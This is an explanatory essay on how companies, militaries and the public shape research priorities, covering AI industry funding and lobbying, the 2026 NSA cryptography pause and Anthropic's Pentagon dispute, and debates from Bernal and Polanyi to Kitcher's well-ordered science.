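Suppose a company can spend $100 million on one of two AI projects. The first would help shops to aim their advertising, and the second would help clinics in poor countries to diagnose disease. (The figures are invented.)

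| | Advertising | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the research | $100 million | $100 million |
| What customers would pay | $300 million | $60 million |
| Total benefit to society | $350 million | $1 billion |
| Company's profit | +$200 million | −$40 million |
| Society's net gain | +$250 million | +$900 million |

The company chooses advertising over the diagnosis project. This does no harm and leaves society $250 million better off, but society misses the $900 million gain that the diagnosis project would have brought. A safety rule would not change the choice, because both products are safe. To make the diagnosis project equally profitable, somebody would have to add $240 million to what the clinics can pay.

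Suppose the first project leaves the company with data, software and experienced staff that cut the cost of the next advertising project to $60 million. Its profit rises to $240 million, and it would now take an extra $280 million to make diagnosis equally attractive. If a third advertising project would cost only $40 million, that extra amount rises to $300 million. This is a financial form of what Collingridge called entrenchment, since the longer the company works on advertising, the more money it takes to move it to diagnosis, even though the value of a good diagnosis has not changed.

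### Has corporate money changed what AI researchers study?

Universities used to do most of the basic research in AI, while companies worked on applications. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* describes how a few companies with better access to data, computing power and skilled people began to break down this division. In 2004 about a fifth of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry, and by 2020 almost 70 per cent did. Over roughly the same period, the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one author from industry rose from 22 to 38 per cent. Researchers moved partly for the pay and partly because few universities can afford the equipment that the most advanced research now needs (Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention (and Money) Is All You Need*).

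The effect of these changes on the choice of topics is harder to show. Klinger and colleagues used software to sort AI papers in a large online archive by topic, based on their summaries, and then measured how evenly the research was spread among the topics. By most of their measures, variety grew quickly after 2012 but stopped growing around 2017, even as the number of papers rose rapidly. They also compared random samples of 1,000 papers with and without authors from companies. The company papers covered a narrower range of topics by every measure. Companies published relatively more on advertising, recommendation systems and chips for deep learning, while universities published relatively more on medical scans, epidemics, and law and ethics.

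This fits the theory well, but the evidence that companies caused the narrowing is weak. When the researchers compared 188 organisations, allowing for how much each published, companies were narrower by a statistically significant margin in only 5 of 18 versions of the test. The narrowest organisations included Google and Microsoft, but also Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. These universities have close ties to the technology industry, so company influence might explain their narrowness too, or the best-funded researchers everywhere may have chosen the same method because it was working.

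Later studies have also found modest differences. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 50,000 papers from ten leading conferences. Companies had funded about 10 per cent of those published from 2018 to 2022, while public and non-profit bodies had funded 51 per cent. A typical company-funded paper received 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none, so company-funded research had more influence than its share of papers suggests. But it drew on only a slightly narrower range of subjects. Company-funded papers made 77 per cent of their citations to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75 per cent for papers with other outside funding. The study identified funding from acknowledgements, which leave some of it out, and did not count free access to a company's models or computers.

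*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on generative AI by five large developers and six American universities. About 18 per cent of the companies' papers and 13 per cent of the universities' were about safety and reliability, which suggests that companies do not ignore the subject. However, the companies concentrated on testing and adjusting models before release. Only 4 per cent of their papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when models are in use, such as persuasion, misinformation and errors in medical or financial settings.

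This gap may exist because companies have little reason to publicise the harm their products do. But the universities did hardly any better, at 6 per cent, perhaps partly because companies hold the records of how people use their systems and seldom share them. A company can therefore limit what outsiders study even if it doesn't fund or employ them.

Companies can also restrict what their own staff publish. In 2020 Google objected to a paper on the risks of large language models co-written by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its AI ethics team. Both had left by the following February. Google said Gebru had resigned, which she denied, and it dismissed Mitchell for breaking its rules on data. This one dispute does not show how often companies restrict publication, but it gave other researchers at Google a reason to be careful.

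Companies made nearly all the leading AI models from 2021 to 2024, and they released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the code used to train them. But they now write few of the most cited papers. Universities wrote 68 per cent of AI papers in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, and the number of company papers among the year's 100 most cited fell from 17 in 2021 to 6 in 2024. It is more likely that companies are publishing less of their best work than that they are losing influence. If so, universities still write most of the papers but know less and less about the leading models.

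### Lobbying, elections and standards

Companies also influence the laws that make some kinds of research more profitable than others. Meta reported spending about $26 million lobbying the US federal government in 2025. OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to about $3 million in 2025.

The sums in the 2026 American elections were much larger. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. It wants a single national AI policy instead of differing state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety bill. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. AI companies therefore funded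 both sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate frontier AI. That debate is narrower than the question of whether the country should spend so much of its research money on frontier AI.

Laws are usually hard to trace to a particular lobbyist, but the European Union's AI Act is a fairly well-documented case. In 2022 European legislators were considering wording that could have classed general-purpose AI systems as "high-risk", a category with heavy testing and record-keeping duties. In a paper sent to officials, OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself and that the label should depend on how somebody used it. Time magazine obtained the paper and reported in 2023 that the European Parliament's version of the Act did not treat such systems as inherently high-risk. The final law gave general-purpose models a separate set of duties.

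OpenAI got much of what it had asked for, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, and legislators may simply have found the argument convincing. The decision affected safety and also which kinds of systems developers had reason to build, because heavy duties on every general-purpose system would have encouraged them to build narrower tools instead.

Standards bodies later supply much of the detail in such laws. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets an official European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, reported in 2025 that companies and consultancies held 55 per cent of the 143 places on the main committee writing these standards. Companies have much of the necessary expertise, and they can afford to send an engineer to years of meetings, which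 a patients' group or a small university often cannot.

### Moving between jurisdictions

A multinational company that dislikes a rule can take its work elsewhere. In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit California required. Permit holders had to report crashes and times when a human driver took over. California cancelled the cars' registrations, and the next day Uber loaded them onto trucks bound for Arizona, where the governor had promised to welcome them. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, and the state suspended the company's tests.

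California's reporting rules might not have prevented her death, but the move shows that one state can do little to control the pace of research when a neighbour competes for it. California could keep the tests off its own roads, but they moved to Arizona, where other people bore the risk.

Companies can move research to another country more easily than they can withhold a product, because withholding a product loses them customers. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. Apple kept its new AI features from European iPhone users in 2024, citing an EU competition law, and introduced them in 2025 with the law still in force. The EU has about 450 million people, many of them wealthy enough to make compliance worthwhile. A small or poor country that passed similar laws would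 have more reason to fear that companies would stay away.

### The case for letting companies choose

Defenders of corporate research point out that companies have to sell what they build, so the choices of millions of users affect what they develop next. The evidence that research follows market size supports this, and a ministry could easily be slower to notice what people want. But users can choose only among products that already exist, and richer users have more influence. When advertisers pay for a free service, the company also has to please them, which may explain why advertising features so heavily in companies' AI research.

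Competition should help as well, since rivals can try different ideas and no committee has to guess which is right. There is some evidence of this in AI, where some companies let anyone download their models, others keep them private, and small developers have found cheaper methods. For example, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI carefully selected the training data for one of its models, which matched xAI's Grok 4 on several tests despite being nearly 90 times smaller. However, Klinger and colleagues found signs that individual organisations were broadening their research while the variety of research across the field stayed the same. That could happen if rivals were all adding the same topics. Even many competing companies may choose the same method if it offers each of them the quickest return.

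The strongest argument for industry's role is how much it spends on research. American businesses spent $65 billion on AI research in 2023, whereas federal agencies outside defence allocated about $1.5 billion to AI in 2021. The years and definitions differ, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Some of this private research has been of great public value. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins, and the company gave scientists free access to the results.

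AlphaFold also depended on public research. It was trained on protein structures that scientists, many of them government-funded, had determined and shared over about fifty years. No company would have paid for that collection, because it led to no obvious product and any rival could have used it. The AAU, an association of American research universities, argues that market incentives draw private money towards work with a clearer return. Its members depend on federal grants, so they have an interest in this argument, but national figures support it. Business pays for a much smaller share of basic research than of R&D as a whole.

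## How do militaries and security agencies shape research?

Governments pay for much of the basic research that companies neglect, and in the United States a large part of that public money goes to defence. At the end of the 1950s, defence accounted for about four-fifths of federal spending on research and development (R&D). Its share fell as the space programme grew, rose to nearly 70 per cent in the late 1980s, and has been around half in recent years. In 1960, American defence agencies paid for more than a third of the world's R&D. Germany and Japan have long given defence only a few per cent of their public research budgets.

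These totals overstate the military's influence on science, because most of the money goes into designing and testing particular weapons. Basic research receives only about 2 per cent of the Pentagon's budget for research, development and testing. But even a small sum can strongly influence a young field with few other funders, such as computer science in the 1960s.

### Grants, first orders, secrecy and training

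Militaries influence research most directly by paying for it. After the Second World War, the US Navy's research office became the main funder of university physics while Congress was still arguing over a civilian science agency. The navy often let scientists propose their own topics. The Pentagon founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. ARPA's managers chose the problems themselves and then looked for people to work on them.

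One of those problems was how to let researchers in different cities share expensive computers. ARPA paid for a network, the ARPANET, which linked its first two sites in California in October 1969. The telephone company AT&T turned down an offer to take it over in the early 1970s. In 1983 the Pentagon moved the network to the set of communication rules that the internet still uses, and then gave military users their own network. The engineers had published their designs for anyone to copy, which helps explain how a defence project became a civilian one.

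A military can also shape research as a customer. New components are usually expensive and unreliable until factories have made many of them, so ordinary buyers wait. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented the integrated circuit, the ancestor of today's computer chips, with their companies' own money in 1958 and 1959. In 1962, military and space programmes bought nearly all American output, at an average price of about $50 per circuit. They wanted light, rugged electronics for the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft, and cost mattered little. By 1968 the average price had fallen to $2.33, and most buyers were civilian.

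Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change predicts that a rich customer will steer research by raising the profit from inventing what it wants. The public gains if it later wants the same thing. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble described a case where he thought the public did not gain. The US Air Force needed complicated aircraft parts, so it paid for machine tools that followed numerical instructions. Noble argued that this money pushed aside a simpler method, which recorded and replayed a skilled machinist's movements and would have suited small workshops better. Others think the simpler method would have lost anyway.

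Secrecy keeps research results from people who could build on them. Under a 1951 law, the US government can order inventors not to disclose what is in their patent applications, even if they paid for the work themselves. More than 5,000 of these orders are in force. Nobody outside the government can judge how many useful products the orders have prevented.

The training that defence agencies fund has the longest-lasting effect on research. During the Cold War, they supported thousands of graduate students in physics and engineering, and a person trained in radar or rocketry may work in the field for forty years. When the US government cut back its funding around 1970, the supply of new specialists also shrank. American universities awarded over 1,500 physics doctorates in 1971, and the number fell by more than a third over the next decade.

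### Did military money change American physics?

In the early 1950s, nearly all federal money for university physics came from defence agencies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, which made nuclear weapons. The historian Paul Forman argued in *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) that this funding changed the content of the science. In his account, physicists believed they were using the military's money for their own ends, but they had lost control of their discipline's direction as the military turned it towards techniques and devices.

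Forman's main example was the research that led to atomic clocks and lasers. In 1951 Charles Townes of Columbia University thought of the maser, the laser's microwave forerunner, while in Washington for a meeting of a navy committee on very short radio waves. The navy was interested in using the waves for radar and communications, while Townes wanted them for studying molecules.

Daniel Kevles replied in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990) that Forman was comparing the physics of the 1950s with a pure physics that never existed. Kevles argued that physics has no natural course from which money could divert it, and that physicists helped decide what the military should want. Joan Bromberg added in 2006 that Forman had separated devices from fundamental science too sharply. Some of the people who built lasers also used them to investigate basic questions about light.

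Both sides agree that military money made some fields grow much faster than others. They disagree about whether it distorted research, which depends on what physicists would have studied without it. Archival evidence cannot settle that question. Forman's evidence that device research grew is convincing, but his evidence about what was lost is weaker.

David Kaiser found some evidence that American teachers of quantum mechanics spent less time on what the theory means and more on calculation as enrolments swelled after the Second World War. Calculation is easier to teach and mark in a large class. If Kaiser is right, military demand for physicists changed the discipline by making classes larger, without any order from the military to teach differently.

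### Does defence research replace private research?

Economists have asked whether defence research reduces or increases private research, a narrower question that can be answered with data. Defence research might crowd out private research by paying companies for work they would have done anyway or by hiring engineers they need. It might also lead companies to do more research of their own, if they build on what they learn or share the cost of a laboratory.

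Governments may give money to industries that are already growing, so simply comparing public funding with private research would mislead. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen addressed this problem in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, first circulated in 2019. They studied 26 industries in OECD countries from 1987 to 2009, as well as individual French firms. Military budgets rise and fall largely because of wars and politics. When a country's defence research budget grows, industries that depend on it heavily, such as aerospace, gain far more than those that don't, such as textiles, regardless of how either industry is doing. The economists used each industry's usual share of defence research to predict how much it would gain from a change in the national total, then measured how private research responded to those predicted gains.

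On average, a 10 per cent rise in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research spending by 5 to 6 per cent. They also employed more researchers, so the extra money did not simply go into higher salaries. Productivity improved, and private research in the same industry also rose abroad.

The percentage is a poor guide to what a particular grant will do. For example, if companies in an industry spend $1 billion on research and the government spends $200 million (invented figures), a 10 per cent increase in government spending costs $20 million and brings in $50–60 million of private money. If the government spends $1 billion and companies spend $200 million, the same percentage increase costs $100 million and brings in only $10–12 million.

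The method would also overstate the effect if the same wars brought large weapons orders that encouraged companies to do more research. Still, this is much better evidence than a list of famous inventions, because it includes the projects that led nowhere. It counts against the claim that defence research mainly displaces private work. But the comparison is only between more and less defence research, so it does not show that defence is the best use of the money. Civilian research might have drawn in as much private money or more.

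### The first quarrel over publishing codes

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Until the 1970s, it and its allies did most of the advanced work in cryptography, the mathematics of codes. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a public line.

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to a large engineering society that academics presenting papers on encryption might break arms export law. The blog post *Thomas Massie Fought the NSA* (Rachelandthecity, 2026) quotes his warning that such ideas, "uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect". The agency said Meyer had acted on his own, and a Senate committee agreed. Hellman spoke at the next conference anyway, and on a lawyer's advice he also presented the work of two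 of his students. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but withdrew it after protests.

According to Rachelandthecity, the agency then asked Congress for a law to limit publication and did not get one. It settled for a voluntary arrangement in which researchers could send it their papers before publishing them. Bobby Inman, who had directed the NSA, told scientists in the early 1980s that the government might impose restraint if they did not practise it. Some researchers sent in their papers, but open research kept growing. In 1985 President Reagan directed that federally funded basic research should normally stay unrestricted, and that the government should classify any that needed control.

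The NSA found a company easier to persuade than a university. In 1989 it objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's who then worked at Xerox, and Xerox agreed not to release the paper. The activist John Gilmore got a copy and posted it online.

### The cryptography pause of 2026

AI made the question urgent again. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) openly describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with an AI model. One weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other worked on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

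By December Anthropic was keeping its latest cryptography findings secret. On 2 December the NSA and other agencies announced that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. The agencies urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption, which should withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet", promptly told the government, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and saw no immediate threat to the public. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) notes that neither the companies nor the government had said which standards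 were affected.

The statement does not mention a pause, but the press had already reported one. In Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Reuters journalists cite two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November. The agency was also considering security clearances for people doing this kind of sensitive work, and a right to see significant findings first.

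VandeHei (2026) also reports the request in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, but found it unclear whether every company had complied. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed the reports on 8 December. However, several news organisations had the story from their own sources, and OpenAI's Sam Altman told a podcast that the government was right to decide how such research happens. The NSA therefore probably made some request, although how far it went is uncertain.

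A good argument for a pause is that replacing the encryption in banks, phones and government offices takes years, and anyone who learns of a flaw before then can exploit it. Developers also guard their own secrets, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, accepts part of this argument. In Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, published the day before the joint statement, she welcomes coordination with security agencies and delays in disclosing dangerous results. But she distinguishes caution about disclosure from slowing discovery itself. She argues that people come to trust codes that have survived attacks, and that nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few laboratories. The two companies cited her article to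 support continuing legitimate research. She co-founded a firm that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers share her view.

*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) likewise argues that limits on finding weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed. An unnamed source told Reuters that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. Goldwasser's distinction is useful, but a thief can steal an unpublished discovery, so secret research is only as safe as the company's security. The case for a pause would be stronger if the agency explained how it would use the time.

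The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because a flaw that endangers Americans can help it read foreign messages. Its record gives reasons for both trust and suspicion. In the 1970s it helped strengthen a national encryption standard against an attack that academics discovered only years later, but it also favoured a key short enough for a well-funded attacker to guess. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, suggested that the agency had planted a weakness in another standard, which the government then withdrew.

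The agency seems to have had more success in 2026 than around 1980, probably because so few companies can do the work. The academics of 1980 were spread across many universities and valued publication above almost everything else. An AI company can stop a project with one instruction to its staff, and it has many reasons to stay on good terms with the government. Because the industry is so concentrated, a security agency can request cooperation that it would once have needed a law to obtain.

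### Who sets limits on military AI?

Companies gave way to a security agency in the cryptography case, but some have tried to set their own limits on the military's use of their technology in weapons. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in 2018 saying the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Its new AI principles ruled out weapons and surveillance that violated international norms.

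Google's withdrawal did not stop the system, because other companies took over the work. In February 2025 Google removed both promises. Google leaders Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to support national security. Google's staff had less influence by then. In 2024 the company had dismissed about 50 people after protests against a cloud contract with Israel. OpenAI had also dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024.

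In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but that its contracts still barred the Pentagon from using Claude to spy on Americans en masse or to wage "lethal autonomous warfare".

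In January 2026 Pentagon head Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept it. Amodei refused on 26 February, arguing publicly that AI was not yet reliable enough to run weapons without human control. He also pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Because these purchases are legal, a promise to obey the law would not prevent this.

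In response, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. OpenAI had meanwhile reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. It said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, but the contract relied more on existing law and technical safeguards.

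Anthropic sued in two courts. In March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked Trump's order and a designation under a separate law, finding that the government had probably punished the company for publicly criticising it. But the federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the exclusion under a 2018 procurement security law, and on 25 September upheld it by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk of the kind the law covers.

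That ruling left the exclusion in force, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the company was weighing its options. The effects may reach beyond the Pentagon, since lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Yet four days after the ruling, Amodei signed the White House accord on AI safety. By December Anthropic was working closely with the government on the cryptographic findings, although the NSA is part of the department that had excluded the company.

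### Is military direction democratic?

Defence research has a better claim to be democratic than corporate research does. US voters elect the president and the members of Congress, who approve the military budget every year and can attach conditions. In 1969, for example, Congress barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct and apparent link to a military function, though it softened the rule a year later.

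On this view, Anthropic's limits were a private veto. Nobody elected Amodei, and an army cannot make plans that depend on a supplier that may refuse a lawful order in a crisis. If the public wants to ban autonomous weapons, it can ask Congress to pass a law. A company with different politics could use the same power to withhold its product from a mission that most voters supported.

On another view, elections give voters weak control over decisions they cannot see. By Mark Bovens's test, the military is more accountable than AI companies were under their voluntary commitments of 2023, because congressional committees can question generals behind closed doors and cut their budgets. But the test also requires that outsiders can see what an institution does, and the military often fails that part. For years, the NSA secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, with the approval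 of a secret court and the knowledge of some members of Congress. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and two years later Congress voted to end it in that form, which suggests that it could not survive open debate and had lasted because it was secret.

Congress has also passed no law banning autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can rewrite it. So when Anthropic refused to remove its limits, it was not overriding a choice Congress had made either way.

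Anthropic's refusal resembled a veto only to the extent that the military could not buy elsewhere. Anthropic was the first frontier AI developer to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, so replacing Claude was inconvenient, but OpenAI was ready to sell. When there are several suppliers, a company that refuses is mostly declining certain work, as any contractor may. If only one company could supply a vital system, its terms would amount to public policy, and the case for overruling it would be much stronger.

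A company's limits are also a fragile protection for the public, because the company can remove them, as Google did after seven years, and a rival can take a contract that the company refuses. But Anthropic's refusal made public a disagreement about surveillance and weapons that contract lawyers would otherwise have settled in private.

The cryptography pause had even less democratic backing than the Pentagon's contract terms. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA's proposed rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. VandeHei describes the agency's wider vetting of unreleased models as "like a secret regulatory regime", and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He thinks this is smart and proactive, and it may well have prevented harm. Soghoian's understanding, in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), is that the experts who know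 the details have promised to keep them secret, so everyone else has to work from hints. Congress could keep the technical details secret and still vote in public on who may halt research, for how long and with what right of appeal.

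## Should the public decide which research is done, and how fast?

Companies and armed forces steer much of today's research, and many people think the public should steer more of it instead. Others doubt that anyone can steer research well. Two scientists working in Britain, J. D. Bernal and Michael Polanyi, set out the opposing positions in the mid-twentieth century.

### Planned science and free science

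Bernal, a crystallographer and Marxist, published an essay called *The Social Function of Science* (1938) and a book of the same name the next year. He argued that hunger, war and most disease were no longer technically necessary and continued only because of outdated political and economic systems. He also argued that nobody needed to do more than three or four hours of unpleasant work a day. He wanted society to direct science consciously towards human needs, which he thought capitalism could never fully allow. The Spectator's reviewer (1939) suggested that the passage on these "plainly remediable evils" could serve as the theme of the whole book.

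Bernal's essay is less democratic than it sounds. He expected scientists to separate people's realistic desires from their fantasies, and he described no way for the public to overrule them. He also did not want anyone to give scientists orders. He believed they already cooperated willingly, guided by "not orders, but advice", and that the rest of society should learn to do the same.

Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher, thought it impossible for the public to direct research. In *The Republic of Science* (1962) he asked readers to imagine several people trying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. If they divide the pieces and work separately, few will fit together. If one person directs the rest, the group can do no better than that person could alone. They will do best if they work in sight of one another, so that whenever somebody places a piece, the others can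 see what to try next. Scientists do this by reading each other's published results, and Polanyi called it mutual adjustment.

He used a similar idea to explain how to divide money between fields. No scientist understands more than a tiny part of science, but each can judge the neighbouring specialities. These overlapping judgements form a chain from astronomy to medicine. A funder who follows these judgements will move money from exhausted fields to growing ones.

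Polanyi also argued that nobody can foresee what a discovery will be good for. In January 1945, somebody on a BBC programme asked him and the philosopher Bertrand Russell about the technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of any. Within months the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing energy in accordance with Einstein's equation.

This is good evidence about Einstein, who could not have had a bomb in mind in 1905, but poor evidence about 1945, when the US government was secretly employing more than 100,000 people to build one under close central direction. Polanyi acknowledged that he had set aside industrial and government laboratories, which is a large exception because most American research spending goes to developing products.

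The jigsaw comparison is also limited because everyone at the table wants to complete the same picture. Mutual adjustment may be the fastest way to finish it, but it does not help a country decide whether to develop a malaria vaccine or a missile.

Polanyi conceded that governments can stop research, as the Soviet Union had stopped genetics for 25 years. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote. If he was right, the public can control the pace of science but not its direction.

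### Who should control American research money?

In the United States, the dispute was about a planned government agency. In 1942, Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia began introducing bills to create one. According to The Wilson Quarterly, he wanted federal research to serve social purposes such as helping small businesses, controlling pollution and bringing cheap electricity to the countryside.

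Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, replied with a report to the president, *Science—the Endless Frontier* (1945). He argued that industry depends on basic research, which scientists do best when they choose their own subjects. AEI's *To Reshape Federal Science Funding, Lawmakers Should Look to the Past* sums up his aim as "support without control". He proposed a foundation whose members would come from outside government and appoint its director. Universities would keep control of their staff and methods.

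The two men agreed more than this phrase suggests. Bush wanted the foundation to answer to the president and Congress. He listed areas where private money would fall short, including housing, farming and public health, and he thought government coordination had brought penicillin to wounded soldiers much sooner.

Kilgore did not want politicians to choose experiments. The Senate Committee on Military Affairs' *National Science Foundation* (1946) contains a later version of his bill. The bill put a presidential appointee in charge and set aside at least 15 per cent of the research budget for health and at least 15 per cent for defence. At least a quarter of the non-defence research money would go to public universities and colleges, with a share for every state. But each institution would have "the widest latitude" to choose its own projects, and the public would have free access to results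 it had fully paid for.

In 1947 Congress passed a bill closer to Bush's plan. The bill gave the foundation's powers to 24 part-time members who had to meet only once a year, and President Truman vetoed it. In his veto message (Truman Library, 1947), he objected that the foundation would be "divorced from control by the people". He added that most members would probably work for institutions eligible for its grants, so even honest decisions would look like favouritism.

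The two sides compromised in 1950. *The National Science Foundation* (Mazuzan, 1994) explains that the president would appoint both the director and the board, as Truman wanted. The foundation's staff then chose projects mainly on scientific merit, with advice from outside scientists, much as Bush had wanted. But by the early 1950s the navy and other agencies were already paying for most basic research, and the new foundation received only $3.5 million in its first full budget, compared with the $33.5 million Bush had suggested for the first year.

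### Three arguments for public control

Neither Bush nor Kilgore had to explain why the public should have a say in research that it does not pay for. Philosophers and political theorists have since made broader arguments, which have roughly this form:

| Basis | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being affected | People should have a say in decisions that seriously affect them | Some research seriously affects people who have no part in it | Those people should have a say in that research |
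| Social order | Citizens should help to decide the basic rules of their society | Some technologies shape a society as much as its laws do | Citizens should help to decide whether and how to adopt those technologies |
| Money and risk | Whoever pays for a project, or bears its losses, should help to set its aims and limits | The public pays for much research and would bear the worst losses | The public should help to set the aims and limits of that research |

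Political theorists call the first premise the all-affected principle. It resembles the Roman law maxim that what touches everyone must have everyone's approval. Taken literally, the principle goes too far. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out in 1974 that if four men propose to a woman, her answer affects all of them deeply, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries.

A defender can avoid this problem by limiting the principle to powers that people cannot escape, as Shannon Vallor does in her testimony to the US Senate, reproduced by the P2P Foundation. She also counts professional standards, shared norms and market incentives, as well as laws, as ways of having a say.

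Deciding who should have a say remains difficult. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that nobody can know who will be affected until the decision is made, so the only safe answer is to include everyone whom any possible decision could affect, which might be most of the world. For research that could start a pandemic, that answer is reasonable in principle, but no institution could put it into practice. A national parliament is a poor substitute because foreigners cannot vote for it, although it is better than a company's board.

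The second argument draws most on the work of the political theorist Langdon Winner. His 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* compared new technologies to acts of legislation. A 2023 guide to the essay, *Langdon Winner. 'Do Artifacts Have Politics?'*, quotes his conclusion that technologies are "ways of building order in our world".

Winner's best-known example was a set of low bridges on Long Island. He said the official Robert Moses had built them low to keep out buses, and therefore the poor and Black passengers who relied on buses. Joerges challenged this story in *Do Politics have Artefacts?* (1999), partly because the law already banned buses from those roads.

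Another of Winner's examples is more convincing and does not depend on anyone's secret motives. Researchers at the University of California, a public university, developed a tomato-harvesting machine and a tougher tomato to suit it. The machine cost over $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the harvest grew. An estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s. The end in 1964 of a programme that had supplied farms with Mexican workers also contributed to these changes. Still, legislators would have debated a law that closed most of the state's tomato farms before passing it.

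In *Democracy and Technology* (1995), Richard Sclove argued for public participation in decisions about technology. He described the Spanish village of Ibieca, which installed running water in the early 1970s. Families bought washing machines, and the women stopped meeting at the village washbasin, where they had exchanged news and discussed village affairs. Sclove did not object to running water itself, but he wanted communities to consider such effects together, which they rarely do when each household decides for itself.

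People may refuse a new technology such as a washing machine, whereas laws are compulsory, but refusing becomes harder as others adopt the technology. Someone without a car may manage well until the local shop closes because everyone else drives to a larger one.

The argument from money and risk is the easiest to accept but covers less research. Taxpayers have a clear claim to set priorities for research they fund. They also have a claim to limit research whose worst accidents would cost more than the responsible company could pay. Neither claim gives the public a right to direct safe private research.

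### Kitcher's well-ordered science

Even if the public should set priorities, simply holding a vote might be a bad way to do it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed an alternative in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He calls science "well-ordered" if its agenda matches the one that an ideal group of representatives would choose. They would do so in several steps:

1. The representatives, who between them hold the full range of views in society, say what they would like research to achieve.
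2. Experts explain what each field has found and could make possible. The representatives also learn about one another's needs and revise their wishes.
3. They agree on a list of goals in order of importance, or vote if they cannot agree.
4. Experts estimate how likely various projects are to reach these goals, and at what cost.
5. The representatives choose a budget and a set of projects, and decide what researchers must not do, such as experimenting on people without consent.
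6. Scientists carry out the work within those limits, and a similar discussion settles how to use the results.

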